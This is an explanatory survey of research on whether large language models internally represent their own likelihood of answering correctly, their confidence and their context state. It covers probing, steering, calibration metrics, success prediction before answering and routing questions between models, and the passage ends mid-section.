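# Do large language models represent their own capabilities, uncertainty and context-window state?

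## What would it mean for a language model to represent its own state?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who rely on these models often want to know whether the model is likely to get a question right, how sure it is of an answer, and whether a long task still fits within the amount of text it can process at once. A model will readily write a sentence about any of these, but the network may not contain anything that tracks them. Researchers have investigated whether it does, mostly in 2025 and 2026, by reading and changing the numbers inside the network.

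"Represent" can mean several things here. In the weakest sense, a model represents a fact about itself when some pattern in its internal numbers varies with that fact, so that a researcher could infer the fact from the pattern. In stronger senses, the model uses the pattern to guide its behavior or to answer questions about the fact. Evidence for the weakest sense is easy to mistake for evidence for a stronger one.

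Most of the work concerns capability (whether the model will get a given question right), uncertainty (how many different answers it might give) and context state (how much space it has used and how much is left). Capability and uncertainty are separate properties. A model asked to name a French river might give any of dozens of answers, yet it will almost surely be right. A weak model asked for the capital of Australia may put nearly all its probability on Sydney, so it has little uncertainty but will probably be wrong. Context state differs from both because anyone with the text can count the tokens used so far, though nobody can count the tokens of an answer the model has yet to write.

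### Inside the model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion adjustable parameters, has 28 layers; Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each token position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

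$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the activation, the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for one token. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. A quantity that layer 20 writes there remains available to layer 30 unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The simplest confidence signal a model offers is the token log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token it picked.

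Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an activation at the end of a question cannot depend on the answer that follows, and an activation just after the answer cannot depend on a later request to rate it. Experimenters routinely choose which position to read in order to control what information the activation could contain.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens, prompt and output combined, that a model can handle in one session. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used models with windows of at least 131,000 tokens. They let each model use up to 60,000 tokens to reason and answer, which left room for a second pass of up to 60,000 tokens to assess its confidence.

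### Probes, steering and patching

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values that predicts some property. To build one for capability, a researcher runs a model on several thousand questions, saves the activation vector $h$ at the last token of each question, and records whether the model answered correctly. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for questions the model answered correctly and low for those it didn't. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher tests the probe on new questions.

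Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the property from other information in the activations. Even a linear probe can fit chance correlations when its input contains thousands of numbers. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and measure how much better the real probe does.

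High probe accuracy still shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, named as a main limitation that the probe is disconnected from the model it examines, so later layers may never use what the probe found. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The label may also be ambiguous. The model would endorse most correct answers, so a probe trained to predict correctness could be detecting the model's own opinion instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, constructed cases where correctness and endorsement differ. Readouts based on correctness labels often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

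To find out whether a direction in the activations does anything, one has to change it. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers $v$ to the activation while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one set of cases, such as high-confidence answers, minus the average on another, such as low-confidence ones. If adding $v$ raises the model's confidence and subtracting it lowers it, the direction has some causal influence on the output. But Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

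Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. Suppose a researcher scrambles the answer in the prompt, so that the model's confidence drops sharply, and then restores a single activation from the undamaged run. If confidence recovers, that activation carried enough information to bring it back. Overwriting an activation with its average over many runs tests whether the model needs that activation. If the overwrite has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use its information, because models often hold the same information in several places.

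*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied verbal confidence, the level a model writes out as a number or category when someone asks for it. In Gemma 3 27B, probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from many token positions, including some where steering (changing the activations) had no effect on the confidence the model went on to state. A researcher who used only probes would have counted those positions as part of the mechanism.

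All three tools require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers apply them mostly to models with published weights, which tend to be smaller and older than the best commercial ones.

### Ranking answers and calibrating them

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. It can score right answers higher than wrong ones, and its scores can match how often the answers are right.

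AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take two correct answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Right order? |
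|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four are in order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers and 60 of them are right, it is overconfident at that level by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

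$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If the four answers' scores rise from 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, their order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the average confidence is now 96%, and only half the answers are right. Conversely, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

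Real models' confidence can also rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) computed confidence from output probabilities for five open models. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, Qwen3 4B and GLM4 9B ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.826, but Qwen3's calibration error was 0.149 and GLM4's was 0.037. On TriviaQA, Gemma3 4B ranked its answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.775, but had a calibration error of 0.411.

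Poor calibration is often easy to fix. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the raw output scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by a single constant chosen on a separate set of questions. After this correction, the calibration error was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. This kind of rescaling cannot create a good ranking if the scores lack the necessary information. AUROC is therefore usually the better measure of what a model represents internally, while calibration matters to someone deciding whether to believe a reported confidence of 80%.

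### Four claims about a self-signal

The weakest claim is that a signal can be decoded. A probe is enough to support it if the probe works on new questions and does better than the random-label control.

Showing that the signal concerns this model, and not only the input, takes further evidence, because a probe that predicts success may only have detected that the question is hard. The test has to compare the model's own activations with those of another system given the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, predicting each model's successes from its own activations and then from another model's. Over all questions, the other model's activations generally did about as well. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions (they agreed on about 80% of the factual ones), so a signal that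 predicted one model's success would also predict another's fairly well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of around 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. That advantage is some evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs cannot. The evidence is limited because the study compared each model with only a few peers, and a different observer might predict its successes equally well.

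Neither result shows that the model's behaviour depends on the signal, which would require an intervention. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. The model declined 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This effect is very large, but it is somewhat unclear what the steering changed. The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was slight. Part of the direction may therefore encode a willingness to answer that doesn't depend on any assessment of the answer.

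Showing that a model uses a signal also does not establish what the signal is about. If a model declines every question that looks hard, its behaviour depends on an internal signal, but that signal is about the question rather than the model. Each successive claim requires a more demanding experiment, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The most demanding claim is that the model's self-reports depend on the signal. A self-report is a model's statement about its own abilities, knowledge or internal state. It is grounded if changing the state it describes would change the report. A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, a model might correctly write that it is unreliable on obscure dates because its training text said so of language models in general. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related objection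 to some published evidence of introspection, showing that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

A better experiment changes the internal state, keeps the text fixed and checks whether the report changes. In the verbal-confidence study, Kumaran and colleagues took a high-confidence case and replaced the activation just after the answer with the one from the same position in a low-confidence case, leaving the question and answer unchanged. The stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Because moving activations between questions always causes some disruption, they also swapped between cases of equal confidence. Swaps between high- and low-confidence cases shifted the stated confidence more than these baseline swaps did. A model's reports can lack this grounding in its internal state even when its behaviour is sensible. For example, it might decline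 all the right questions but state 90% confidence in every answer it gives.

### First-order and second-order confidence

A grounded report could draw on different kinds of internal signal. To tell them apart, researchers borrow a distinction from the neuroscience of decision-making.

First-order confidence comes from the same signal that determined the answer. For example, a person judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right accumulates evidence for each direction and chooses the one with more evidence. Their confidence is the size of the difference. In a language model, the counterpart is token log-probability. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer that uses at least partly different information.

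The two accounts differ most over mistakes, because only the second-order design lets a system recognise an error after committing to it. If a model has just written "Sydney" with a probability of 0.9, a first-order readout of its confidence has to be high, because the same strength of signal produced both the answer and the confidence. A second-order evaluation could use the question and the finished answer together and give a low confidence.

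On most questions, though, both accounts predict that confident answers will tend to be right, so a good AUROC doesn't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires testing whether activations predict stated confidence beyond what log-probabilities explain, or whether interfering with the computation that produced the answer also changes the confidence. Singh and colleagues reserve "second-order" for a representation that is about another internal representation, which is a stricter requirement than a separate evaluation of the answer.

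A separate evaluation is not necessarily a better one. People tend to inflate their confidence in an option once they have chosen it, and a second-order signal in a model could have the same bias. In the abstention study, the model gave its verbal confidence in a separate pass, where it saw its earlier answer. Verbal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected output probabilities did, but adding it to those probabilities improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer.

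## Can activations show, before a model answers, whether it will be right?

To predict whether a model will answer correctly, researchers read its activations at the end of the question, after it has processed every word but before it has written anything. If this signal were reliable, hard questions could go to a stronger model or a person before the first model gave a wrong answer. Researchers first studied a slightly different question, whether a model can learn to predict its own success.

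### Learning to predict success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured two probabilities in Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being true. To measure it, they had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly.

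When the prompt contained no examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for code and mathematical word problems.

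To obtain P(IK), the researchers added a small output unit that produces one number at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. To make the labels, they drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The model therefore learned to predict a success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model asked for any composite number up to 100 would succeed about 75% of the time by picking at random.

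After training on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, the 52-billion-parameter model separated new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested the same predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on four tasks. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC) | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and code (AUROC) |
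|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

So the ability transferred in part. Calibration transferred worse, and the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on new tasks. But its predictions did change sensibly with information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it predicted an 18% chance that the model would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the prediction to 78%, although the training had never included source material.

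Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is in general. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different pretraining data and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on the questions only the other model got right. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected if P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows.

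The main limit of this work is that the training altered the whole model. The results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but it may not have represented its chances of success before the training. Later researchers have mostly left the model frozen and fitted a simple probe to its activations.

### A correctness direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the activation at the final token of each prompt, and averaged these separately for questions the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and questions it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The correctness direction is the difference between the averages:

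$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The score of a new question with activation $h$ is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive score means the activation lies on the "right" side of the midpoint. This is about the simplest possible probe, and it needs little data, since 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. The researchers used a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer for each model. Early layers did badly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

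They fitted the direction on trivia and tested it on five other sets of questions. Three were factual: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two were GSM8K and a set of short arithmetic problems, such as 531 times 955.

They compared the direction with two alternatives. The first was a predictor that did not use the model's activations. It learned from the same trivia questions which ones each model got right, using a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI text-embedding model. The second was verbal confidence, a percentage the researchers asked the model to give before it answered. The figures below are AUROCs, and the averages are over the six models.

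| Test questions | Direction, lowest to highest | Direction, average | Text-only predictor, average | Verbal confidence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.680–0.825 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Short sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
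| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor was better than the direction for five of the six models. On cities and birth years, it lost much of its accuracy, while the direction kept its own. The models' stated confidence usually had almost no predictive value. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B on short sums, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the direction scored 0.835.

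The comparison by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues shows that this direction transfers better than one particular summary of the question's text. They concluded that the activations contain a transferable signal of competence that the text does not, but a different summary might transfer well too. Other baselines have been harder to beat. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a case where a few measures of difficulty, such as prompt length, transferred better than every probe on pre-answer activations.

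Some of the models occasionally wrote "I don't know", even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions they declined this way scored lower on the correctness direction than the questions they answered wrongly. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. High-scoring wrong answers included near misses, such as a year for A. A. Milne that was off by ten. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction tracks confidence.

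That reading is plausible, but the "I don't know" result supports it less than it seems to. The researchers counted those replies as wrong answers when they fitted the direction, which pulls the "wrong" average towards them. Also, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that late activations have to encode a refusal because they are the computation that produces it, whereas a model need not represent whether its answer is correct. The researchers did not change the activations, so the experiment cannot show that the direction causes a model to decline.

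### Word problems, competition mathematics and code

The direction failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 however many trivia questions the researchers used to fit it. They suggested that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions in the model. But the same direction did well on short sums, so a split between facts and arithmetic doesn't explain the failure. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same gap between arithmetic and GSM8K in 2022, with AUROCs of 0.928 and 0.624.

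The set-up probably made GSM8K harder to predict. The example answers in the prompt gave only a final number, so the models had to solve multi-step problems almost immediately, and they got between 10.7% and 44.3% right. In a later study, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 83.5% when it could write out its working.

In that later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. In most of the experiments, the probe had to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right.

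They also searched more widely for the best layer and token position to read from. A chat model receives a few fixed tokens after the user's text, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, for each layer at each of these positions. They selected the combination that did best on a held-out fifth of the training data and ran it once on the test problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, they selected layer 21 and a position a few tokens before the end.

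With this method, the probes predicted success on mathematics problems. On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.86 for every model and setting except a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reached 0.74. A predictor that used only the words in the question scored about 0.77, and one that used only question length scored about 0.70. On GSM8K, probes trained on GSM8K scored from 0.63 to 0.78. Probes trained on MATH scored from 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K, except for the DeepSeek model's probe, which scored 0.52. So activations hold some information about success on word problems, but a probe trained on trivia misses most of it.

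The probes' high scores on code overstate what activations add, because predictions from the words of the question alone also scored well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90 for two small Qwen coding models, which solved only about 15% of the problems. The word-based predictions scored 0.86 and 0.84 for the same models, and for the DeepSeek model they scored higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

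### Does more reasoning weaken the signal?

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much it writes before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read in advance. The separate results tell a less tidy story:

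| Test set | Test problems | Low (AUROC) | Medium (AUROC) | High (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC (school competition) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME (harder competition) | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The average gives MATH, GSM8K and AIME equal weight, and AIME accounts for most of the fall. At the high setting, gpt-oss-20b got 28 of the 30 AIME problems right, so the 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked two failures. On MATH, the largest test, the score did not decline. The same weakness affects their finding that a small neural network recovers much of the lost signal, averaging 0.76 at the high setting. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and its advantage came from those 30 AIME problems.

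The results on AMC are the best evidence that the signal weakens. The researchers also predicted the share of sampled answers that would be right on AMC, and measured the predictions with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for the activation-based predictor fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increased. But it also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, for a predictor that used only the question's words, and that decline can't be due to activations losing information. Part of the decline therefore seems to come from the success rate itself becoming harder to predict. As a model improves, its remaining failures may have less to do with anything visible in the question, and a success rate based on five attempts is a rough measure when most problems are at or near five out of five.

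### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings estimated from the results of secondary-school students who sat the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues used activations on these problems to train one set of probes to predict how difficult they are for students and another to predict how difficult they are for the model.

A problem's difficulty for humans was much easier to predict from activations (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Noise in the success rates explains some of the gap for gpt-oss-20b, which made only five attempts per problem. Noise is a less likely explanation for the Qwen models, whose correlations reached only 0.64 even with 50 attempts per problem.

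As the model reasoned more, the probe's estimate of difficulty for the model also became less correlated with the students' ratings, dropping from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did. But the length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty, so the model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

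This rules out the explanation that the probe only measures how hard a problem is for people. It doesn't show whether the probe measures difficulty for this model in particular or for language models in general.

### Why knowledge and reasoning might differ

One explanation is that by the end of a factual question, such as which country Hungerford is in, the model has probably either retrieved the fact or failed to. Success on a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Its probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, could read the final answer at or near the start of the reasoning on MMLU, a broad test that relies heavily on recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable only gradually.

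*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-3B, the activation after the first step of reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, nearly as well as the full reasoning did. This suggests that much of the signal is present early. But the estimate comes from 89 problems, with a confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840, and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the gap between good and bad attempts widened as the reasoning went on.

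Randomness also limits how well a probe can predict success before a model answers. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, even though its activations before the first token are identical. If a model had a 70% chance of solving each problem in a set, a probe reading those activations could do no better than guess which attempts would succeed. Attempts differ once the reasoning has begun, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning could separate a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Longer reasoning gives randomness more opportunities to change the outcome, though a model can also use the extra length to catch its mistakes.

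Another possible explanation is that the probes pick up different cues. A trivia probe could do well by tracking whether the model is familiar with the person or place in the question. That cue is useless for a GSM8K problem about a girl selling hair clips, where everything is familiar and the steps are the hard part. Kadavath and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Adding arithmetic, missing words and code to the training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, even though the training included no GSM8K problems. The word problems in that experiment came with written reasoning, so the lack of written reasoning in *No Answer Needed* can't be the only reason that trivia probes transfer badly. If this explanation is right, a model may have several partial signals of whether it will answer correctly rather than a single one, and a probe learns whichever signals help predict correctness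 on its training questions.

### Routing questions between models

Even a partial signal can save money if it helps decide which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: a Qwen mathematics model, the distilled DeepSeek model, and gpt-oss-20b at its three settings. For each question $x$, their router picks the option with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

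where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that option $i$ will succeed, $\hat{c}_i$ is its usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2. An expensive option with a 90% chance and a cost of 1 scores 0.70, and a cheap one with an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1 scores 0.78, so the question goes to the cheap one.

| Policy on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
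|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning, every question | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning, every question | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, $\lambda = 0$ | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Router with perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The advertised saving of up to 70% comes from a version of the router that matched the accuracy of high reasoning for about $12.56. But high reasoning costs much more than medium reasoning and is only 0.6 points more accurate. Using medium reasoning throughout would already give most of the saving, and compared with that policy, the router with $\lambda = 0.2$ costs about 12% less and is very slightly more accurate. The better argument for routing is that the version that ignores cost was more accurate than any single option. On AIME, the router matched the accuracy of the best option for about a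 third less, though on only 30 problems. On GSM8K, it gave no benefit, since the cheap Qwen model alone was as accurate and cost slightly less.

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, repeated the experiment on 3,000 MATH problems in ten languages. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of them in English and 14.5% in Swahili. A probe trained in English still ranked problems fairly well in the other nine languages, with an AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language, but its calibration error was 0.125 compared with 0.031. As in the 2022 results, the ranking transferred to a new domain better than the probabilities did.

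Bad probabilities hurt a router because it compares one model's score with another's. Paganelli and colleagues trained a router on all ten languages, using the same total number of examples as for a router trained only in English. The ten-language router got 86.6% of answers right, while always using gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning got 85.9% and the English-only router got at most 80.8%. The ten-language router also cost 13.0% less than always using gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning, and a cheaper setting saved 22.9% with 85.5% accuracy.

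*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the largest test so far. It predicted whether commercial models would answer correctly. Outsiders can't read those models' activations, so it used the activations of a different, open model on the same question. Qwen3.5-122B's activations predicted whether Claude Sonnet 4 would be right with an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.876 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.844 for GPT-5 and 0.798 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the 11 models in this group, the full system averaged 0.856, and the best predictor based on the question's text averaged 0.804. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so part of a predictor's score could come from recognising the type of question. In its best case, the router, which chooses a model for each question, closed 45.6% of the gap between the strongest single model and perfect routing, and cost 74.3% less than the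 most expensive model.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that simple classifiers on activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B could compete with more complex routers. Engineers can therefore use one small model to route each question to one of many models. But if one model's activations can predict another's success, it is harder to argue that the probes detect self-knowledge. Varshney and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B predicted the success of other open models better than those models' own activations did, so its predictions did not depend on those models' knowledge of themselves.

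## Do these probes read the model's ability or the difficulty of the question?

Hard questions, which most models get wrong, often have recognizable features, such as mentioning obscure people or requiring many steps. A probe that detected these features would predict a model's failures well even if the model represented nothing about itself.

The probes trained on students' competition results showed that models do represent difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that similar probes' predictions correlated with difficulty ratings at up to 0.88, but at only 0.58 on school word problems whose ratings came from language models' attempts.

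Shared difficulty alone can produce an impressive AUROC. Suppose models A and B try the same 100 questions, with these results:

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | right | right |
| 20 | right | wrong |
| 20 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

A score that tracks only the difficulty the two models share would have an AUROC of about 0.90 for model A. Suppose the score is high for the 50 questions both models get right, low for the 10 both get wrong, and the same middling value for the other 40. Model A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The 50 easy questions score higher than all 30 that A gets wrong, so 1,500 pairs are in order. The 20 questions that only A gets right score higher than the 10 hard ones, which adds 200. The remaining 400 pairs are ties, which count half and add another 200. The total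 is 1,900 out of 2,100.

That score gives the same value to all 40 questions where the models differ, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Performance on those 40 shows whether a score tracks something about A, but most researchers report results on their full set of questions.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the resulting embeddings. The classifier achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions without access to Llama's activations.

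Some of this came from simple shortcuts. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama's success rate varies so much between subject areas that it can be predicted well just by recognising the area. HotpotQA contains questions with only two possible answers, which a model can often guess. Seo and colleagues therefore tested ParaRel on subject areas absent from training and dropped the two-option questions from HotpotQA. In both cases, they compared the text classifier with a small neural network that read Llama's activations.

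| Test questions | Question text only (AUROC) | Llama's activations (AUROC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

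Both predictors got worse without the shortcuts, but on the short factual questions the text classifier worsened more, so the activations' advantage grew. Seo and colleagues are probably too generous in treating this advantage as the model's awareness of its own knowledge, because Llama also represents the question itself better than a tiny encoder does. For example, its activations may encode much more about how obscure a person is, which would help to predict any model's success.

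Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of the probes' performance comes from the things a question mentions. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a bland sentence, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. The probes kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and just over half on Mintaka, but fell to chance on the school word problems in GSM1K. So on trivia, a probe can achieve most of its above-chance performance by detecting whether the subject is familiar to the model. A person who is obscure to one model is usually obscure to the others, though familiarity may differ a little between models.

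Surface features don't always predict well. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used word frequencies and text lengths to predict whether a model would endorse its first answer, whether it would change that answer, and whether its second answer would be right. The AUROCs were only 0.56 to 0.59. Each probing result therefore needs its own surface-feature baseline.

### Reading the answer instead of the activations

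When a probe reads activations after the model has written an answer, its success may also come from the answer's text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compares probes with a classifier that uses ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness. The answers were conclusions to logic problems, written by small models.

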